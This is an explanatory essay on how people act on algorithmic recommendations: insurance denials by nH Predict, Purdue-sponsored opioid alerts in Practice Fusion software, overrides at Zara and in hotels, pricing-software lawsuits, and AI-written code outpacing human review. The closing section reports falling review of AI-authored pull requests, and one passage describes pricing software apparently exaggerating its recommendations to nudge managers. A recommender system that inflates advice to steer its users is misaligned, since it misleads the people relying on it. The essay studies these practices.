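Suppose reviewers rank patients by need, which is normally distributed, and refuse everyone below a certain line. Raising the line by about half a standard deviation increases the denial rate from 10.9% to 22.7%. The newly refused patients are all just above the old line, so a doctor who reads one of their files may reasonably find the denial debatable. In 2022, though, UnitedHealthcare refused nearly 39,000 more requests than it would have at its 2020 rate.

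Regulators could not see this increase in the totals that insurers had to report, because those totals combined all types of care and post-acute care makes up only a small part of all requests. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate was 7.3% in 2019 and 7.6% in 2022. CMS began a pilot programme in 2026 to collect denial rates by type of service, and it expects to require them from 2027, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

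Checking individual denials can show how many were wrong overall if independent reviewers choose the cases at random. The inspector general of the US health department checked a sample of denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Because the sample was random, the inspector general could use that rate to estimate that insurers wrongly refused 84,812 requests over the year.

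### Why appeals are a poor detector

Appeals also review single decisions, but patients choose which ones. The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing-home requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14%, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

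Of every 100 denials, then, patients appealed 18 and won 17. Nobody re-examined the other 82. If every reversal corrected an error, between 17% and 99% of denials were wrong, depending on how many of those 82 were wrong. The true share is probably well inside this range, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. The patient's doctor may have sent in missing records. KFF also suggests that insurers may give in to keep a case from reaching an independent reviewer, because losing there can lower their plan's public star rating.

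The best-known figures on nH Predict are weaker. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a November 2023 lawsuit, allege that patients appeal only about 0.2% of denials and win about 90% of those appeals. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the widely repeated claim that the program has a 90% error rate comes from this allegation. If the plaintiffs' numbers are right, 100,000 denials lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which are little evidence of how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The 0.2% is also far below the 12% of denials, across all kinds of care, that Medicare Advantage members appealed in 2023.

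The inspector general's numbers are firmer, and the 19 insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). But the numbers are for one month and concern admissions, whereas the nH Predict dispute is mainly about when a stay should end. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it had issued since 2023 and how often patients who won an appeal then received another notice.

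Even a high reversal rate is a poor way to detect a rise in denials. If an insurer doubles its denials and the same shares of patients appeal and win, the rate stays at 95%. The number of appeals doubles, but each reversal restores care for only one patient and doesn't change the practice that led to the denial.

The denials that nobody appeals also look like savings. If 83 of 100 denials stand and all of those patients get home care instead, the insurer saves about $12,700 per patient at ordinary Medicare's 2022 prices, or more than $1 million in total. The insurer's accounts don't show that a patient went home too early unless she later returns to hospital.

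An email about a January 2023 meeting said that UnitedHealthcare had seen "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care. The group at the meeting wanted to make the correct decision earlier, partly by collecting better medical information at the start. It also asked whether machine learning could flag cases that resembled those patients had appealed.

Such a system could help patients or hide the problem, depending on how the company used it. If reviewers used the flags to find and fix the causes of wrong denials, everyone would benefit. If they only took more care with patients who were likely to appeal, appeals and reversals would fall while other patients still received wrong denials. The emails don't show which approach UnitedHealthcare chose, or whether it built the system at all.

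### Medicare's rules on algorithms

Under rules that took effect in January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. In February 2024 CMS told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. An insurer cannot end care because of a prediction alone, and must reassess the patient before it issues a termination notice.

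If naviHealth's medical directors had followed this guidance in 2019, Walter's denial would have been hard to defend. But the guidance covers individual decisions and does not address targets for average stays. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a predicted date from influencing the person who assesses the patient. The subcommittee recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive software and write rules to keep it from influencing reviewers.

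CMS has been reluctant to go further. In 2024 it declined to require insurers to report which software they used in a prior authorization decision, because it thought the effort would outweigh the benefit. In April 2025 it chose not to adopt a rule it had proposed the previous year on insurers' use of AI.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* in late 2026

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose care UnitedHealth stopped paying for in this way.

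In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs have to show that the company broke this promise, which is a narrower question than whether nH Predict is accurate.

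UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, and to allow a wider search for evidence only if the plaintiffs won that point. The judge refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Starting with a few case files would have helped the company, because a physician's signature on each denial could look like proof that a physician had made the decision. Evidence of a target for thousands of stays is more likely to be in training material and performance reviews than in individual case files.

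On 9 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action.

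By August the two sides were arguing over money. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth did not provide what it promised. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts may not second-guess premiums a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs object that the company raised this defence too late (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The case was still open in late September, and the court had not ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

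## Prescribing alerts paid for by an opioid maker

Between 2016 and 2019, thousands of American doctors saw prompts about pain treatment that looked like ordinary clinical advice. An opioid manufacturer had secretly paid for the prompts and helped design them.

The prompts appeared in electronic health record software from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company. It gave the software free to tens of thousands of doctors and other prescribers, and earned money partly from drug companies that paid to sponsor clinical decision support alerts. These messages appear while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggest a test, an assessment or a treatment.

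The evidence is firmer than in the cases against Zillow, RealPage and UnitedHealth, because Practice Fusion admitted most of the facts. In January 2020 the company accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true. The criminal charges, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), allege slightly more. Both documents call the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", but the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) noted that the details matched Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. In November 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to paying Practice Fusion.

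### How Practice Fusion sold the alert

Purdue sold three extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. In 2013, Purdue and Practice Fusion discussed, but never built, an alert that would help doctors check whether a patient was at risk of abusing opioids. By March 2015, a Practice Fusion salesperson was telling colleagues that the average OxyContin dose was falling because doctors had grown hesitant, and that Purdue was considering pain assessments at every visit.

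Practice Fusion estimated that an alert about pain would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5–11.3 million in extra revenue, or 5.8 to 7.8 times the alert's cost. Practice Fusion knew that selling alerts on this basis was unlawful. One employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment (ROI) out of the written proposal and added, "We'll walk the client through the ROI."

Purdue's marketing staff were more cautious about the return. They expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids of any brand, which would earn Purdue twice what it spent, and later lowered the expected return to 1.31 times the spending. Purdue paid $959,700, split equally among the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. The companies nevertheless agreed in their March 2016 contract that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of any Purdue product.

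### Three alerts and a menu

Practice Fusion switched on the programme on 6 July 2016. It consisted of three alerts:

- The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
- The second suggested a questionnaire called the Brief Pain Inventory if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
- The third suggested a follow-up plan if the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

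Suppose a woman sprains her ankle in September and rates the pain 5. Six weeks later she comes back with a stiff neck, which she rates 4. Neither problem is chronic, but together they trigger the second and third alerts. Her doctor opens an alphabetical drop-down menu of ten entries, including biofeedback, physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and surgery. The seventh is "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The doctor can choose another entry or ignore the alert.

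The menu did not list any Purdue product, but a listing was hardly necessary, since Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

### Who designed it

Purdue's director of electronic marketing, who was not a doctor, took part in most of the important choices. The director and the marketing team picked the questionnaire. The director also helped define chronic pain, had to approve the logic that triggered the alerts, and asked for extended-release opioids to appear as an option. Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alerts, and a physician at each company approved the result.

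In April 2016, Purdue's physician warned that the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids, and that "it can not look as if we are causing a change in Rx" (prescriptions).

Most of the menu came from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about preventing opioid abuse. The article was not meant as a guide to treating chronic pain. Purdue's staff asked for the article's treatments plus opioids. Less than four months before the launch, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. People working on the alert at both companies read the guideline but did not apply it.

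| Medical guidance in 2016 | What the companies built |
|---|---|
| Start with immediate-release opioids (CDC) | One menu entry for both kinds, shown even for patients who had never taken opioids |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release ones (CDC) | The same entry for two separate pain scores of 4 |
| Prefer treatments other than opioids (CDC) | Opioids listed on an equal footing with the alternatives |
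| Screen for substance-use disorder and check prescription records (journal article) | No such step |
| Make a follow-up plan whenever an assessment finds pain (Medicare's quality measure) | A prompt for a plan only if the pain was chronic or had scored 4 or more twice |

A busy doctor had little reason to object to the menu, because every treatment on it suits some patients. But a pain specialist could have found most of these faults in an afternoon by comparing the triggers and the menu with the CDC guideline, without any data on prescribing. The companies could have had this comparison done before the first alert appeared.

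### More than 230 million alerts

The alerts ran until April 2019. In its charges, the U.S. Department of Justice counts more than 230 million alerts in one place and more than 230 million patient visits in another. The two counts may not be equivalent, since one visit could trigger several alerts.

An earlier count suggests that the number refers to alerts. By the end of November 2016, Practice Fusion had recorded alerts during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 healthcare providers, or about 142,000 visits a day. At that rate, there would have been 142 million visits over the roughly 1,000 days of the programme, though use of the software could have grown. In those first months, the average provider saw the alerts at about ten visits a week.

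### Whether doctors prescribed more

Prosecutors said doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for extended-release opioids after an alert. The total is weak evidence of the alerts' effect, because many of those patients would have received the same drug anyway.

Prosecutors said that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, and concluded from this that the alerts led to "tens of thousands" of additional prescriptions. Practice Fusion admitted the higher rate, and a heading in the facts it accepted attributes additional prescriptions to the alert. But those facts do not include the number, which comes from the charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* against Purdue repeats it. None of these documents gives the two rates or a method for calculating the number. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*,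 a scholarly article on the settlement, presents the number as fact.

Doctors who received the alerts may have differed from the others in ways that affect prescribing, because the second and third alerts appeared only for patients in pain. For example, of two doctors with 1,000 patients each, one might have 400 patients with lasting pain and the other 40. Suppose both prescribe extended-release opioids to 5% of their patients with lasting pain, with or without an alert. The first doctor would see far more alerts and prescribe the drugs to 20 patients instead of 2, but the alerts would not have caused the difference.

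A properly chosen control group would solve this problem, and one may have existed. A Purdue document from October 2016 mentions a test group and a control group of providers. If Practice Fusion had withheld the alerts from providers at random, the difference in rates would be good evidence of steering. The court documents do not explain how Practice Fusion chose the control group or whether prosecutors used it.

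Practice Fusion also told Purdue in December 2016 that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the launch, most of all in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine. The shift is stronger evidence of an effect because the CDC was urging the opposite at the time. But the extended-release share can rise without any additional prescriptions. If doctors write 900 immediate-release and 100 extended-release prescriptions one month and 700 and 100 the next, the extended-release share rises from 10% to 12.5%.

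In a poster at a public symposium, the companies reported a result that seems to point the other way: the share of care plans with opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. The poster covered the plans doctors recorded, not the prescriptions they wrote. The alerts also led doctors to record thousands more plans each month, so the number with opioids could have risen while the share fell. For example, if the monthly total doubled from 5,000 to 10,000, plans with opioids would rise from 1,655 to 2,020.

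Research on other alerts makes an effect plausible but far from certain. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, a review of 32 articles, describes an alert that promoted prescribing guidelines. The alert did not change the total number of opioid prescriptions. The share that followed the guidelines rose from 12% to 31% at one practice but did not rise at another.

The alerts probably increased extended-release prescribing, since the admitted difference and the reported shift both suggest an increase. Its size is much less certain.

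Even if prosecutors are right, each alert had a tiny effect. 50,000 additional prescriptions would be one for every 4,600 alerts, so a doctor who saw ten alerts a week would write one extra prescription in about nine years, which is too few for the doctor to notice. The extra prescriptions would also have gone to fairly few people, because patients on these drugs often renew them every month. At that rate, the 2,777 new patients that Practice Fusion forecast would receive 50,000 prescriptions in a year and a half. Any of those patients who became addicted could be severely harmed.

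### Who could see the totals

Doctors who used Practice Fusion had more freedom than the property managers who used RealPage's software and the case managers who used naviHealth's. They could ignore an alert without explaining why, and neither Practice Fusion nor Purdue had the power to punish them. However, a medical practice could see only its own prescriptions, while Practice Fusion could compare thousands of practices and report the results to Purdue.

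Purdue was wary of documenting how the alerts affected its sales. In June 2016, after its physician raised concerns again, the company changed the plan for analysing the results but not the alerts themselves. According to the charges against Purdue, the new plan no longer focused on switches to extended-release opioids or on extra sales of Purdue's products. When the marketing staff asked that autumn for an analysis of the commercial impact, an executive was unsure whether Purdue could do one "in this environment".

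At the December meeting, Practice Fusion also reported that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the worst result of any treatment it compared. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between doctors, because patients who receive these drugs may have pain that is harder to treat. The result was still a reason to look more closely at who was getting the drugs, but Purdue took no steps to do so.

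A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme because it lacked a proper legal review. Practice Fusion then supplied material for a review but left out the programme's commercial purpose. The alerts ran for more than two years after that.

Both companies therefore reviewed the total, at least in outline, but this did not protect patients. For Purdue's marketing staff, the purpose of the programme was to increase extended-release prescriptions, so they saw a chart that would have alarmed a public health official as a sign of success.

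### The $145 million settlement and Purdue's sentence

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The total consisted of a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the $959,700 the company had received from Purdue, and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. It does not measure the harm from the opioid alert, because the civil settlements also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that the company had obtained certification for its software by deception. The civil claims remain allegations, except for what Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case.

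Prosecutors suspended the criminal charges on the condition that Practice Fusion let an independent body approve every sponsored alert in advance. The company also had to publish the evidence, and it put more than 400 documents online in April 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.’s Resolution* (2020). Prosecutors later accused the company of breaking the agreement. Practice Fusion denied this, but in March 2022 it accepted a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension of the agreement, EHRIntelligence reported.

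A federal court sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026, after a wait of more than five years, to pay a fine of $3.544 billion and forfeit another $2 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The case covered Purdue's payments to Practice Fusion and also its marketing to doctors it had good reason to suspect of prescribing opioids without a medical purpose. Purdue was bankrupt, and the Department of Justice expects to collect only $225 million, according to KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026). Its bankruptcy plan took effect on 1 May, and a new company with a public-benefit mission was to replace Purdue, according to Mulvihill's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal* (2026).

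### Rules on decision-support software

Prosecutors used an older law, the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids payment for recommending drugs or services that federal health programmes cover. The statute applied because Purdue paid Practice Fusion, and would not have covered the same menu if the company had built it unpaid, through carelessness.

Rules for the software still rely heavily on the doctor's judgement. Since December 2016, federal law has exempted many decision-support tools from regulation as medical devices if doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A federal rule published in January 2024 required certified record software to let doctors look up more information about these tools, including who funded them. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing much of that requirement. A doctor who learns that an opioid maker funded an alert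 can discount its advice, but cannot see whether prescribing has risen across the other practices that receive it.

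## Hotels and shops where managers often override

Doctors who ignored Practice Fusion's opioid menu often had good reason to. But researchers have found that managers in some shops and hotels frequently override recommendations, and that their firms can earn less as a result.

### Merchants at a car-parts retailer

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha describe an experiment at a car parts retailer whose software recommended what to stock. The retailer's merchants, who manage its product range, could override the software. The researchers report that the overrides significantly reduced profits, by 5.77%.

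That average combines products with growing sales, on which merchants did better than the software, and products with level or falling sales, on which they did worse. Local knowledge is a plausible explanation. When a car model is only three years old, few of its parts have worn out, so the software has little sales history to work from, but a merchant may have heard from garages that a certain pump keeps failing. For a part that has sold steadily for a decade, the merchant probably knows little that isn't in the sales figures. The retailer would presumably have earned the most by allowing overrides only for products with growing sales.

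### Markdowns at Zara

The Spanish fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. Every week, one manager per country decides how much to cut the price of each category of clothes. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended the prices predicted to bring in the most revenue, and clearance revenue in the two test countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software elsewhere but left the final decision to the managers. Their bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

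Zara's managers often overrode the prices recommended to them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined the winter sale of 2010 in 56 countries. Managers charged exactly the recommended price 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% where franchise companies ran them. At least half of the recommendations were to leave a price alone, which managers could accept by doing nothing, yet the median markdown they chose was 19.9%.

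The managers were still using the rule they had followed before Zara had the software. They divided the remaining stock by the week's sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale period. Suppose a manager has 100 coats priced at €60, sells 20 a week, and has four weeks left. The stock would last five weeks, so the old rule calls for a cut. If she keeps the price, she sells 80 coats for €4,800 and has 20 left over. If she cuts it to €45 and sells all 100, she takes in €4,500.

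Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that each additional week the stock was likely to last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point and made the overrides larger. In franchise countries, managers priced below the recommendation 38.5% of the time and above it 15.1% of the time. In the other countries, the figures were 22.6% and 16.4%.

The overrides therefore also shared an error, if the 2008 test is a good guide to which prices were better. Managers in dozens of countries used the same rule of thumb, so their mistakes did not cancel out, and shoppers paid less. Any single markdown would have looked like a sensible way to clear old stock.

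A heavier workload led some managers to let the software decide and others to fall back on habit. For each additional price category they had to handle, franchise managers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to override the software, but managers in countries where Zara owns its shops were 2.6 points more likely to.

Zara tried to reduce overrides by changing the information it showed managers. In 2011 it began showing them their revenue relative to the original value of their stock, which had no clear effect on how often they accepted recommendations. In 2012 it added their own figure from the same week a year earlier. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to other countries. It rose most among managers who had accepted recommendations least often, although some of that is probably a natural drift back towards the average.

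By 2013 revenue had improved along with acceptance. Zara had changed the screen everywhere at once, so the improvement may have had other causes, but it fits the result of the 2008 test. More acceptance was probably good for Zara.

### Fifteen hundred room prices a day

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine family-run hotels that paid a European company a fixed fee for recommended room prices. Each hotel had only about 50 rooms, but it set a separate price for every room type and future arrival date. The data contain almost 6 million daily prices over about 14 months, or roughly 1,500 per hotel per day.

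The software changed each recommendation about once a week, while managers changed each price about once every 35 days. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* attributes this delay to the large number of recommendations. Copying a recommended price took one click, but entering a different one meant opening another screen and typing it in.

When managers did change the price of a room whose previous price had matched the recommendation, they set exactly the recommended price 84% of the time. The rate was 95% if the recommendation had moved by at least 10%. For all rooms, it was 66.5%.

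When managers changed a price, they used the software's recommendation 84% of the time. But the software changed its recommendations five times as often as managers changed prices, so managers used only about one new recommendation in six. A hotel owner who saw only the second figure might wrongly conclude that the software hardly mattered.

### Why a designer might exaggerate

Managers who entered their own prices changed them by about 0.72% on average for every 1% change in the recommendation. They sometimes had information that the software lacked, such as that the hotel's chef was on leave. But if such information were their only reason to depart from a recommendation, they would overshoot it about as often as they fell short, and the average would be close to 1%.

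Garcia and colleagues conclude that managers expected the recommendations to be exaggerated. The software company had a motive to exaggerate because it advertised how much its clients' revenue had grown. It wanted managers to update prices often, but they tended to ignore small changes. Overstating a change could get a busy manager to act sooner.

Suppose the best price for a room rises from €100 to €110. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.2, so it would recommend €112. A manager who expects the exaggeration and makes five-sixths of the recommended increase charges €110, but one who copies the recommendation charges €2 too much. The designer has to weigh faster updates against the errors of managers who copy the recommendations.

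Garcia and colleagues had no access to the software's code and inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded. Managers who were attached to the old price would also move only part of the way toward the recommended price, so the estimate of 1.2 depends on their model of how managers think.

The software apparently exaggerated price decreases as much as increases, and its recommendations were about equal to actual prices on average. Over a year, many of the errors should cancel out. But in a week when nearly all the recommendations go up, they would all be too high.

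Garcia and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the software set every price itself (auto-accept without limits). Compared with never changing a price, the managers' current practice reduced losses from wrong prices by only 1–2%. Full automation would have reduced them by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. The managers had better information than the software but seldom took the time to use it. About 80% of the gain from automation would have come from changing prices more often.

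To measure these gains, the researchers deliberately left out hotels next to another client of the software company. If two neighbouring hotels both automated their prices with the same company, their profits might also rise because they competed less.

### Moving halfway, four times

A manager can override every recommendation and still end up close to the recommended price. Suppose a room costs €100 and the software recommends €120 every week. The manager thinks this is too much, so each week she raises the price only halfway from its current level to €120.

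| Week | Old price | New price | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100.00 | €110.00 | 50% |
| 2 | €110.00 | €115.00 | 75% |
| 3 | €115.00 | €117.50 | 87.5% |
| 4 | €117.50 | €118.75 | 93.75% |

After four weeks, she has closed 94% of the gap. Her acceptance rate is zero even under RealPage's definition, which counts any rent within 1% of the recommendation as accepted. Her price of €118.75 is 1.04% below the recommended €120.

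If she closes a share w of the remaining gap each time, the share left after n rounds is

(1 − w)ⁿ.

If a manager moves half of the way each round (w = 1/2), 1/16 of the gap, or about 6%, remains after four rounds. A manager who moves only a quarter of the way each round needs ten rounds to get equally close.

Her partial overrides don't prevent a steady rise either. If the recommendation goes up by €1 every week and she always moves halfway to it, her price soon rises by €1 a week too, staying €1 below the recommendation. After a year, the recommendation has risen by €52 and her price by about €51.

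This result depends on her starting each time from the old price, which already includes her earlier concessions. If she instead estimated €100 from scratch every week and moved halfway from there toward the recommendation, she would charge €110 every week. Managers with 1,500 prices to watch probably don't do that often. Garcia and colleagues' main analysis covers only rooms whose last price had matched the recommendation, so it can't show what managers do after several partial moves.

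A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that software has little influence. A hotel could measure the influence by hiding the recommendations for randomly chosen rooms and comparing their prices with those of the other rooms.

### A laboratory test of the right to override

Overrides can also change how firms compete. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants acted as firms competing in pairs. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one if it charged no more than 4. If the prices were equal, the firms split the customers. Participants played five games of many rounds each, usually against a new opponent.

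The researchers offered some participants an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high. The algorithm starts at a price of 4, which maximises the two firms' combined profit. If either firm charges anything else, it drops to 1 as a punishment, and it returns to 4 only after both firms have charged 1 in the same round.

One group of 100 set prices without the algorithm. Another 100 could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game, and the last 100 could get recommendations that they were free to override in each round.

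| | No algorithm | Full delegation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share who chose the algorithm | – | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, last game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

The option to override raised adoption by 29 percentage points, but prices were lowest in the group that had it. In the last game, that group's average price was 0.90 below that of people who had no algorithm.

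Participants followed a recommendation to charge 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. When they departed from it, they usually undercut their rival, which triggered the punishment, a recommendation that both firms charge 1. Many participants ignored that recommendation too. The algorithm repeats it until both firms charge 1 in the same round, so punishments that should have lasted one round lasted about two on average, and one lasted 21.

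People without the algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high together. Normann and colleagues think the recommendations disrupted this learning. In the group with full delegation, prices fell because some participants who had kept control undercut the algorithm, accepted a round of punishment and then undercut it again. They earned 210 points every two rounds instead of the 240 they would have earned by cooperating, but their opponents earned only 30.

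In this experiment, most people adopted an algorithm that could have raised prices and often followed it, yet customers paid less. Real landlords and hotels differ from the participants in many ways. For example, they face many competitors, and their software may not punish anyone. Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence of higher rents in a market where landlords could also override recommendations.

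Later research by some of the same economists shows that advice can also raise prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants built their own pricing rules on a screen modelled on commercial tools for online sellers. Warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model mostly led to higher market prices. Participants could not override their rules during the 50 rounds, which may help explain why the two experiments had such different results.

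### Casino hotels in court

Guests of casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over GuestRev, a Cendyn program that recommends room prices at least once a day. Hotels can put it on "autopilot", which accepts recommendations automatically, and staff need special permission to override a price. The guests alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate.

The plaintiffs lost in August 2025. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that each hotel's contract with Cendyn left the hotel free to set its own prices. Hotels might accept most recommendations out of trust or convenience. The judge compared Cendyn to a research firm that sells the same study of customers' preferences to several hotels, which can all use it and still compete.

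The guests originally claimed that the hotels agreed with one another to follow the software, but they dropped this claim on appeal. Bea noted that hotels could still break the law by agreeing to follow recommendations that were not binding. The analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential data with their rivals, which the guests did not allege. The court did not decide whether a hotel may hand over its pricing entirely.

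A second group of guests had more success with a lawsuit over the same company's software in Atlantic City. A lower court had dismissed their case against the casino hotels, but on 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, revived it. The court held that the guests had plausibly alleged a price-fixing agreement among the hotels, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) points out that the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of this kind proceed.

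The Atlantic City guests kept the claim that the Las Vegas guests dropped, and they made a stronger allegation about data. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the Third Circuit read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's private data "along with" similar data from its competitors. The two rulings may therefore conflict less than they seem, although Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the Supreme Court could take up the question. The Atlantic City guests still have to prove their allegations.

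They also allege that the hotels accepted nearly all of the recommendations, according to the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that supported their appeal. Proving this would not show that the software raised prices. A hotel might accept nearly every recommendation because the software forecasts demand well, and the hotels in Garcia and colleagues' study might have profited from doing so. It might also accept them because it expects its rivals to accept theirs. To tell these explanations apart, a court would need to know how the software used rivals' data and what the hotels would have charged without the software.

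## Software firms that accept AI-written code by the thousand changes

Programmers now receive much of their code as recommendations from AI models. The AI company Anthropic makes a coding tool that asks users for permission as it works. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code contributions in September 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports this figure from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

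Anthropic did not define "contribution", which could mean a single line or a large set of changes, or say how much of the code people altered before using it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a few months earlier, in May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measured the quantity of code, not its quality.

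Zillow eventually had to resell the homes it had bought, and so learned how much it had lost. Software firms that accept thousands of AI-written changes have no comparable point at which they learn how much they have gained or lost overall.

### From a suggestion to a release

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The agent edits several files, runs the program and reports that it works. The developer looks over the result and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the firm's shared code. Automated tests check whether the program produces the expected results on chosen inputs. A colleague then reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for revisions. After approval, the developer merges the change into the shared code, and the firm releases it to customers. If something breaks, someone can revert the change, which restores the earlier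 version.

The developer and the colleague can both reject the agent's code. But the colleague mostly sees the 60 lines that changed, and may not know that another team wrote a usable discount function last year.

The developer's own check may also have become weaker. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who compared their reviews with the time before AI-written code, 49% said authors were now unable to explain a change more often, and 26% said less often. One reviewer used to read trusted colleagues' code less closely, but now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's.

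### When code grows faster than the number of reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Their number had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

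As the company's volume of pull requests grew, the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

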